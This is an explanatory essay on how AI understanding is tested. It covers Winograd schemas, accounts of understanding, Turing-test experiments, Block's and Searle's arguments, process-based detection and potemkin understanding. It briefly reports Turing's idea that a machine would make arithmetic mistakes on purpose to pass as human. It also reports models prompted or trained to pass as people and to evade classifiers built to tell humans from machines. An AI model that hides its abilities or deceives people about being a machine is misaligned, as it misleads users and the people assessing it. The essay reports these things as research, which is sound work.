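# Testing AI for Understanding: Behaviour, Internal Structure and the Limits of Human Yardsticks

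## What does it mean to test an AI system for understanding?

People often say that an AI system understands English, or chess, or what a customer wants. Researchers can collect two kinds of evidence to check such a claim. In a behavioural test, they judge the system only by its outputs for given inputs, such as its answers to questions. In an internal-structure test, they judge it by the representations and computations that produce those outputs, which requires working out what the system's parts do.

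Most tests of AI understanding are behavioural. Developers usually track progress with benchmarks, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes as quantitative tests made up of standardised questions, each with a single correct response. Many benchmarks take their questions from tests written for people or use human answers as the answer key. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether such questions measure the same thing in machines as in people.

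Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words (a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, where billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine how the lists combine and change. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a particular text are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions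 and give answers that human raters prefer. Many recent models also learn to write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is output like any other text, so assessing it is still a behavioural test, even though it can look like a view of the model's internal workings. A test of internal structure examines the weights and activations themselves.

### The Winograd schema

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar doesn't mark this switch, and a human reader presumably follows it by knowing that things fail to fit when they are too large or their container is too small.

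A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis gave the example of councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) offered a collection of these pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell it from a person in a typed conversation. The paper accepts Turing's view that behaviour is the right evidence but objects to conversation as the test. To pass, a machine has to pretend to be a person, since an honest reply to "How tall are you?" would give it away. A program can also use jokes and clever asides to avoid ever answering a question directly,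 and two judges who read the same transcript may disagree. A Winograd item avoids these problems because it has two possible answers, only one of which is right, so a computer can mark it.

The sentences come in pairs so that a program can't pass by using simple tricks. Suppose a program always picks the noun nearest the pronoun. It gives the same answer for both versions of the trophy sentence, so it gets one right and one wrong, and over a whole test it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Any other cue that ignores the swapped word does no better. The swapped word itself could still reveal the answer, however. Levesque and colleagues warned against sentences in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since racecars and speed often appear together in text. They expected a test without such sentences to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a vast quantity of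 English would not help much.

For some years, Winograd schemas seemed to be a good test of common sense. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of sixty related pronoun problems. But by November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, where people score around 95%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom had helped to devise the test, recount this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* and conclude that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for having common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that clever engineers would find ways to handle this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

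Part of the explanation is that the sentences were less Google-proof than they looked. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, and that association alone is enough to pick the answer. By one count, 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%) can be solved through simple associations of this kind.

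*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looked for subtler cues by deleting the two candidate answers from each sentence and still asking the model to choose between them. Without the trophy and the suitcase, for example, the sentence becomes something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A model with no cues to use should score about 50%. RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on Winograd-style items, scored 89.7% on the intact sentences, 60.7% with the candidates deleted, and 64.9% when only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun was left. So the remaining wording did help the model choose some answers, but cues of this sort fall well short of accounting for a score near 90%.

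Elazar and colleagues also tried stricter marking, giving a point only when the model got both sentences of a pair right. RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, against a chance level of 25%. This is the lowest score possible with that number of errors, so practically every error fell in a pair whose other sentence the model answered correctly. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, RoBERTa chose the same noun both times, and swapping a word such as "big" for "small" did not change its answer. In the other four fifths, its answer changed with the word, as a reader's would. When the researchers withheld the extra training and kept the strict marking, the popular models of the time did no better than chance. The researchers attributed most of the apparent progress to training on similar items.

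These models are small by present standards, and few people now doubt that a language model can work out whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The episode still matters because people wanted to know whether RoBERTa understood the sentences it got right, and the scores did not settle that. The answer depends partly on what understanding is.

### Three accounts of understanding

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have no agreed definition of understanding. Three working accounts cover most of what people in this debate seem to mean by it, and a different kind of evidence counts under each.

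On the ability account, understanding a concept means being able to use it across varied tasks. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) puts this mathematically, defining a domain by a set of questions and understanding the domain as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. For any interesting domain, the set is too large to ask in full, so a tester asks a sample and estimates performance on the rest. Good explanations speed up testing, because a sound explanation in effect answers many similar questions that the tester didn't ask. A system that understands "fit" should interpret the trophy sentence correctly, but it should also be able to say whether a folded shirt would go in the same suitcase, and what to do if the lid won't close. Behavioural tests suit this account, provided they cover a wide enough range of tasks.

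On the internal-model account, a system understands a subject if it contains a representation whose structure corresponds to the subject's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) develops a version in which the representation has to capture the right patterns and relations in its target. Someone who holds this view will want an internal-structure test. Right answers are indirect evidence, because something other than a good representation might have produced them.

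Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, have an example that separates the two accounts neatly. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements and gets 83% of the items on some assessment right. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out air friction, so EQUATION gets only 76%. Which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects? Anyone who takes the score to be what understanding consists in has to say LOOK-UP. On the internal-model account it is EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP has a list. A defender of the ability account can reach the same verdict by another route, though: ask about a time that is not in the table, and LOOK-UP has nothing to return. Much of the practical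 disagreement between the accounts shrinks once the test goes beyond the cases a system might have stored.

The disagreement between behavioural and structural accounts of understanding remains because each has a difficulty that the other lacks. For behavioural accounts, any finite set of correct answers is compatible with more than one general ability. For structural accounts, an internal representation that the system doesn't use hardly seems enough for understanding. If brain scans showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but they kept misapplying it, few teachers would say that they understood the law.

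On the dependence account, to understand something is to grasp how the facts about it depend on one another. This account has the longest philosophical history of the three. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, trace it to Wittgenstein's remark that understanding consists in "seeing connections", and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes such understanding as seeing why things are as they are and not merely that they are. "Grasping" and "seeing" are metaphors, which the philosopher James Woodward explains as the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?"

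This may not differ much from having an internal model, if the model is a causal one. But a system might track objects accurately and predict what they will do next without understanding why. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use case studies from the philosophy of science to argue that a representation can simulate the world without amounting to human-level understanding of it.

Under the dependence account, behavioural and internal tests are both useful. What-if questions are behavioural tests, and a Winograd pair amounts to a very small what-if question: if the thing had been too small instead of too big, which thing would it have been? But a system can also memorise the answer to a what-if question if the question is common enough. An examiner who suspects this will want to look inside the system to see whether it represents the dependence and uses that representation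 to produce the answer.

None of the three accounts requires consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) separates definitions of machine understanding that require consciousness from those that don't, and the tests described here apply only to the second kind.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked 480 natural-language processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. 51% agreed and 49% did not. People who thought the models understood pointed mainly to the quality of their text and to benchmark scores that often equalled or beat human ones. Their opponents replied that a system with no experience and no mental models of the world has learned the form of language without its meaning. Both sides could have been right, because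 evidence of ability doesn't settle whether a system has an internal model of the world. This helps explain why the argument has been so hard to resolve.

Mitchell and Krakauer lean towards the internal-model account. They hold that human understanding rests on concepts, meaning compact mental models that include causes, and that the language models of 2022 largely lacked them. They also doubted that psychological tests designed for people could show whether a machine understands, since it may pass by using correlations no person could hold in mind. But they left open whether such correlations, if they let a system do everything that understanding lets a person do, can still fairly be called spurious or are a new, non-human form of understanding. The second answer comes easily on the ability account, but on the internal-model account it depends on what the correlations amount to inside the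 machine.

Performance has improved greatly since then. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The disagreement has changed much less. In July 2026, *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues) still described an impasse between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching".

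### Competence, performance and two kinds of error

Psychologists distinguish competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, what it shows on a given occasion. A test records performance, so the examiner has to infer competence, and that inference can fail in two ways.

One error is to credit a system with an ability it lacks. Voudouris, writing about the study of animal and machine minds, retells a nineteenth-century report of a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the thumb-latch with a paw. The cat may have understood the mechanism, copied people, or found the movements by trial and error. The observation fits all three explanations equally well. To distinguish them, we would need to see the cat try a slightly different latch. She should have little trouble with it if she understood latches, but would probably fail if she had learned a fixed routine.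 RoBERTa's 89.7% also fits several explanations, and we would need to test the model on slightly different problems to distinguish them.

The opposite error is to miss an ability that the test-taker has. Someone who has packed suitcases for forty years but reads no English will fail the trophy item, and nobody would conclude that this person doesn't know what fits into what. The mistake is easy to spot with people, but with a machine it is much harder to tell which of a task's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested.

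Both errors bear on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, quotes Mitchell's warning that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. Winograd schemas, for example, are labelled a test of common sense, but they directly measure skill with pronouns, and perhaps not with pronouns in general. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models that do well on the schemas with specialised programs for working out what words refer to. The specialised programs did relatively poorly on the schemas but were more accurate than the language models on certain pronouns in ordinary text.

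A test can credit a system with understanding it lacks or miss understanding it has, and guarding against one error can make the other more likely. For example, requiring a model to get both sentences of a pair right withholds credit from a system that relies on a cue pointing the same way in both. But it also penalises a system that understands and occasionally slips. If such a system gets 95% of sentences right and its errors are random, it will get only about 90% of pairs right. Tests of internal structure face the same trade-off. An examiner may give credit for a representation that plays no part in the model's answers, or overlook one that the answers depend on because the available tools cannot identify it.

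## Does imitating a person well show understanding?

An imitation test, such as the well-known Turing test, is a behavioural test that a machine passes by being hard to tell from a person. A machine might pass without understanding anything, or fail despite understanding a great deal. If good imitation did show understanding, examiners would not need to agree on what to ask, because the judges would choose their own questions, and nobody would have to look inside the machine.

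### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it, because he thought that settling it by the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to holding an opinion poll. He proposed a game in which an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with them, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then let a machine take the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most later versions drop the man and the woman, and have a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

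Typing keeps looks and voices out of the game. Turing did not want to mark a machine down for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But the questions can be about almost anything, and his examples are requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move.

Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong and gave only a partial answer, that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. So he took a pass as good evidence and left open what a failure would show. In the same passage, he pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away.

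### What happens when machines play

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of the three-party version. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from an online panel, who were randomly assigned to judge or to play the human. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Some of the programs had a persona prompt, an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026 with an added experiment that gave 205 new people fifteen minutes per game. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports the results of both experiments.

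| System | Persona prompt | Length of game | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 17% |

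If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick the program as the human half the time. In the five-minute games, they picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which is significantly more than half, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine in 73% of the games. Something in the conversations did distinguish GPT-4.5 from people, but the judges mistook it for a sign of being human.

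The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's weights, so the model presumably understood as much in the games it lost as in the games it won. ELIZA's result is another reason to doubt that these scores measure understanding. ELIZA is a 1960s program that follows simple rules, mostly turning the user's own words back into questions. It did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write working software, but hardly anyone would say that the two understand English equally well.

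Most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to decide they were talking to a human when they saw a typo, a gap in knowledge or a casual reply. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

Conversation is only one of the things a machine can imitate. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 trials in which a judge had to say whether a person or a machine had produced an answer. In the language tasks, the people and systems captioned images, gave a one-word association to a cue, or held a conversation. In the vision tasks, they named an image's main colour, listed three things in it, or moved their gaze around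 it (a program does this by outputting a sequence of points). An earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, sums up each task in a score called detectability:

D = ½ × [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

Here p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges correctly called human, and p(M|M) is the share of machine answers they correctly called machine. A score of 0.5 means the judges could not tell humans from machines, and a score of 1 means they always could. Human judges scored 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations. Their scores on the vision tasks work out to between 0.56 and 0.58. Many of the systems were old and fairly simple, so these scores are surprisingly close to chance.

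However, a low score can reflect poor judges as well as good machines. When Zhang and colleagues laid the same gaze pattern over different pictures as a check, judges were right only 50% of the time, so they probably had little idea what normal eye movements look like. On captions, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples recognised 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine ones, while people recognised 67% and 46%. Blenderbot was the easiest conversational system for the classifier to detect, but the hardest for human judges.

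The judges in those trials read finished conversations. In a separate experiment, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 live through a phone app and identified the machine every time. Some of the clues had little to do with understanding. For example, the model might say it was an AI program when asked an unsafe question, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. When the researchers switched to a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, the judges began to make mistakes in chats of up to eight exchanges.

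The system that did a task best was also not always the one that imitated people best. The captioning system GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP's captions were harder to tell from a person's. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a half-hidden dog that people mistake for a wolf. A machine that answers "wolf" matches the human response but misidentifies the animal.

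### Block's lookup machine

Sharper judges and longer games would deal with some of these problems, but in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of questioning would be enough to show that a system is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could behave the same way whatever they were asked, yet only one might be intelligent.

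Block's example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation of some fixed length, such as an hour. Its makers write out in advance every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and carries on in this way to the end. It does nothing except match strings of characters. The argument then runs as follows:

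1. Suppose that being intelligent is nothing more than being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. The lookup machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, for as long as the test lasts.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent. (Block put it on a level with a toaster.)
4. So intelligence must be something more than that ability, and the difference lies in how a system arrives at its replies.

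Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument also threatens the ability account of understanding. The falling-objects program LOOK-UP did not threaten that account, because its table has gaps that new questions could expose, whereas Block's machine has none. His machine is imaginary, but real networks can also produce the same outputs while differing internally.

A committed behaviourist would reject the third premise. Someone who thinks that intelligence just is the ability to converse can say that the machine is intelligent, and that we feel otherwise only because we know how it works. Few people find this easy to believe of a machine that only searches a list.

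How long would the list have to be? The games that Jones and Bergen ran give a realistic size for a short conversation, with a median of eight messages. Suppose that the judge sends four of them. The table needs an entry for every sequence of messages that the judge might have sent so far, and each entry holds one reply. If there are M possible messages at each turn, the number of entries is

N = M + M² + M³ + M⁴ ≈ M⁴

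To estimate M, take messages of about 40 characters, which is roughly the length of "What did you have for breakfast today?" In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries something like one bit of information per character. In other words, the text so far narrows the next character down to the equivalent of two equally likely options. That makes about 2⁴⁰, or 10¹², plausible messages of this length, so

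N ≈ (10¹²)⁴ = 10⁴⁸

The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a table for four short questions needs one entry for every hundred atoms in the planet. With three more questions, it needs about 10⁸⁴ entries, more than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. These figures are rough and probably too low, because judges can also type nonsense, which needs a reply too, and Jones and Bergen allowed messages of up to 300 characters. A table for four plausible messages of that length would need around 10³⁶¹ entries.

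### Replies to Block

So nobody could ever build the machine. Block accepted this but said it didn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every logically possible case, including a universe large enough to hold the table.

The size of the table does matter if conversation is used only as evidence of understanding. Each extra question of 40 characters multiplies the number of entries by about a trillion, so any real machine that can keep replying sensibly must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Even the small table has about 10³⁶ times as many entries as LLaMa-3.1-405B has weights (405 billion). In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued from the universe's limited storage capacity that passing a long enough test would be good evidence of intelligence.

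I find no fault in the arithmetic, but it only rules out one way of cheating.

ELIZA uses a small set of rules, yet judges took it for the human in 23% of the five-minute games. A larger program could combine memorised phrases, stock evasions and loose associations, like the link between roofs and repairs that is enough to solve some Winograd sentences. These methods can probably handle questions about someone's weekend, so whether the program passes depends on whether the judge asks something they handle badly.

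Another reply is that the lookup machine's conversation does show intelligence, but it is the intelligence of the people who wrote the table. Block agreed, which is why he denied that the machine had any of its own. Similarly, a thoughtful letter is good evidence that its writer is intelligent, not that the paper is. This reasoning does not rule out intelligence in every program that people write, because a program that works things out can deal with a question its makers never considered, whereas the table has an answer only if one of its makers already thought of it.

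Language models are trained on text that contains an enormous amount of human thought, and a model that repeats a memorised explanation is passing on somebody else's understanding. That is a much less plausible account when the model solves a problem that appears nowhere in the text. A judge can't tell from the conversation alone which of the two has happened.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. Asking the machine about this morning's news could support this view. Its makers finished the table before the conversation began, so the machine can't give an informed answer, and a behavioural test could expose it. Block could respond by limiting the test to subjects that don't change, or by giving the machine a news feed and a table with an entry for every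 possible feed. The second table would be far larger, but the machine would still only match strings.

In a later essay, distributed to students of the online course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block describes Turing's proposal as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. But Turing's paper does not claim to define thinking, and the lookup machine does not refute the weaker reading that passing the test is evidence of thinking. Doctors use thermometers to look for infections even though heatstroke can also raise a person's temperature. The strength of such evidence depends on how often the sign appears without the thing it is a sign of. In 1950 it was hard to see how a machine could converse well without understanding much. A system trained on vast quantities of human writing has had ample opportunity to learn how people sound, so a pass is weaker evidence now than it would have been then.

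### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a similar-looking argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

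Block objects to one way of producing replies. His argument allows that a program with a different structure, such as one that reasons about what the judge has told it, could be intelligent, and examining its internal workings could show whether it is. Searle's conclusion applies to programs of any structure. The rule book might describe a lookup table, a system of logical inference or a simulation of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He held that in each case the program only specifies how to handle symbols by their shape, and that no amount of symbol handling can supply their meaning. If he was correct, finding the right computations inside a model would not prove understanding any more than a good conversation would.

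The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole book, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese. His critics say that he would then have a second system running in his head, and that his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence of what that system does or doesn't understand. They disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for understanding. Better test scores are unlikely to settle this, because Searle granted from the start that the answers would be excellent.

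### Could a machine understand and still fail?

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he suggests that a machine would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it. A machine that adds instantly and correctly would therefore have to hide its speed and accuracy. In line with Turing's suggestion, the judges in San Diego treated ignorance as a sign of a human.

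In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, Robert French (1990) argued that a machine would need to do far more than pretend to be bad at arithmetic to pass as human. His interrogator surveys ordinary people before the test and then puts the same questions to both candidates, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a glamorous film star. Most English speakers would have an opinion, although no one has taught them the answer. French thought that such opinions come from countless associations that people pick up by living with human bodies in a human culture. The interrogator would be able to identify a machine that lacked this history, however intelligent it was.

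French compared the Turing test to a test of flight devised on an island where the only flying things are seagulls. The islanders decide that a machine can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats both fail this test. In the same way, he said, the Turing test can detect human intelligence but will miss other kinds.

Language models challenge part of French's argument. They have no bodies or childhoods, but they are trained on the writing of people who do, and many of the associations seem to come through in text. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, human judges did worse at telling people from machines on word associations than on either of the other language tasks. A trained classifier did much better than the judges on word associations, and still beat them when it was trained on as few examples as they had seen. French's interrogator also relies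 on survey statistics, so French may still be right that a careful enough comparison would expose the machine. His main point would still hold, because the differences a classifier detects need not be failures of understanding.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, objected to the test as an experiment and as a goal. A machine passes when judges fail to find a difference, so the experimenter has to confirm a null result. This is a weak design because careless judges, short conversations and small samples all make a difference harder to find. Judges also differ in skill, so the same machine can pass with one group and fail with another. They objected to the goal because they thought trying to build an imitation person distracted from building useful machines, much as trying to copy birds had distracted the pioneers of flight.

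Jones and Bergen's design partly answers the experimental objection. Most judges caught ELIZA, which shows that they could detect a large difference, and GPT-4.5's 73% is a positive finding, not a null result. LLaMa's 56% is more exposed to the objection, since a bigger experiment might have shown a difference from 50% in either direction.

### Same scores, different processes

Imitation tests usually compare finished answers. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the pattern of choices and actions along the way. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to people and to AI agents (models that can operate a web page). The results cover 97 people and 150 agent runs, 50 each for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On each trial, the agent received a screenshot and returned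 an action, such as clicking a particular spot.

For every task, the researchers recorded an overall score and several process features. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks with different risks and rewards. The score depends on the winnings, and the process features include how often the player stays with a deck after a win and switches after a loss. When people repeat back a list of digits, the features include whether they remember the start and end of the list better than the middle. The tasks also included CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People and agents did equally well at these, but they clicked the tiles in a different order.

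The agents' scores were statistically no different from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to separate human sessions from agent sessions, and measured its success by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen human session as more human than a randomly chosen agent session. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On the 13 matched tasks, classifiers given only the scores averaged 0.55, which is close to guessing, while those given the process features averaged 0.88.

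This is still a behavioural test, because clicks and choices are outputs, which a large enough lookup table could also reproduce. The features give some indirect evidence about mechanism, since psychologists have spent decades linking patterns like these to how human memory and attention work. But some of the differences may come from the way the agents took the tests. In one task, players turn over numbered tiles to decide which of two rows has the higher values. The instructions for people included a points penalty for each tile, but the agents' written prompt did not mention one, which could easily affect how many tiles the agents turned over.

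Rmus and colleagues were trying to tell humans from machines, and any reliable difference serves that purpose, so 0.88 also doesn't measure missing understanding. For example, people remember the start and end of a list best because human memory has limits, and lacking those limits doesn't make a machine worse at understanding lists.

They also tested whether training could remove the difference. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million choices by people in over 160 psychology experiments. It works only with text, so the comparison used three tasks that could be written as text. Centaur's process features differed from the human average by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. A classifier labelled 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with 7.6% of GPT-5's and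 none of Gemini's or Claude's. Centaur had learned to choose more as people do, but that is no reason to think it understands the tasks better than GPT-5.

Training aimed directly at the process features raised the rate further, with a 70-billion-weight Llama model passing as human in 90.5% of its sessions. On a task it had not been trained on, the model's rate fell to 18%, about what it had been before any of this training.

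## When does a high score on a human test mislead?

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. He answered by tapping a hoof, either to give a number or to choose from a list. Sceptics suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was absent. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

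By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had found another explanation. He varied the conditions and discovered that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners' expressions changed slightly, without their realising it, when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when he saw this. Even when Pfungst tried to keep his own face still, Hans could read it.

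Pfungst exposed Hans by thinking of another ability that would produce the same answers as arithmetic, then finding conditions in which the two abilities would produce different answers. Harder questions would not have worked, because Hans could have given the square root of 144 as easily as two plus two, as long as the questioner knew the answer.

Most tests of AI systems use questions, answer keys or scoring designed for people. Exam designers guard against the ways people get marks they don't deserve, such as guessing or copying. But a machine may get the right answer in ways the designers had no reason to consider.

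### Controls from research on animals and infants

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post based on her talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Melanie Mitchell uses the story of Clever Hans to argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study animals and babies. Animals and babies can't explain how they reached an answer, and researchers can't safely assume that they think like adult humans. Psychologists who study them therefore routinely run controls like Pfungst's.

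One of her examples is a long dispute about whether infants prefer helpful characters. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies reached for the triangle. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, and that nothing bounced in the scene with the square. When they made the circle bounce in both scenes, the babies chose the two characters equally often. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that small changes in the new scenes might have stopped the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

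The original team had already run several control experiments, for example to check whether babies simply liked upward motion, but they hadn't thought of bouncing. Mitchell says this sort of exchange is normal in developmental psychology and rare in AI, where researchers often report a model's accuracy on a benchmark and do no further tests.

She offers six principles for better testing. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in things that aren't human, and should doubt their hypotheses enough to run controls. They should also vary the test items, ask what mechanism produced the answers, separate competence from performance, and study errors as closely as successes.

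Her own work with Martha Lewis shows why it is useful to vary the items. A 2023 paper had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one of them, the string "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to make the same change to "pqrs". Lewis and Mitchell kept the puzzles but changed the alphabet, either by reordering some letters or by replacing letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. The models may have relied on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet in a way that people did not, much as Hans relied on seeing the questioner's face. But a model could also understand the analogy and lose track of the order of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet.

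### Why a few questions are enough for people

If a pupil defines a haiku well, a teacher will usually conclude that the pupil knows what a haiku is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to explain why this inference is reasonable for people and when it fails for models.

Suppose a haiku is any three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. The strings of text relevant to this concept include possible definitions of a haiku and poems that someone might offer as examples. Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of the concept as a function that marks every such string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, which they write f*, marks every string correctly. An examiner can ask about only a few of the strings.

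A few questions are usually enough to test a person's understanding, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. The paper's example is a person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. The table below adds an invented model and an invented second person, who thinks any three short lines make a haiku.

| String | Correct (f*) | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three short lines | Model |
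|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5-8-5 poem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first person gets all three strings wrong, so any of them would reveal the mistake. The second person gets the 5-7-5 poem right, so an examiner who asked only about that poem would wrongly give credit. But both people misjudge the definition. If nobody misunderstands haikus in any other way, a person who judges the definition correctly must have the right interpretation.

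Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have, including the correct one. A keystone S is a smallest possible set of strings that meets this condition:

If f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The model in the table judges the definition correctly but accepts a poem with eight syllables in the middle line. Nobody in H does both. In the paper's terms, a model has potemkin understanding if it gets every string in a keystone right but its interpretation is not f*. The paper calls each string the model gets wrong a potemkin, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to look prosperous from outside.

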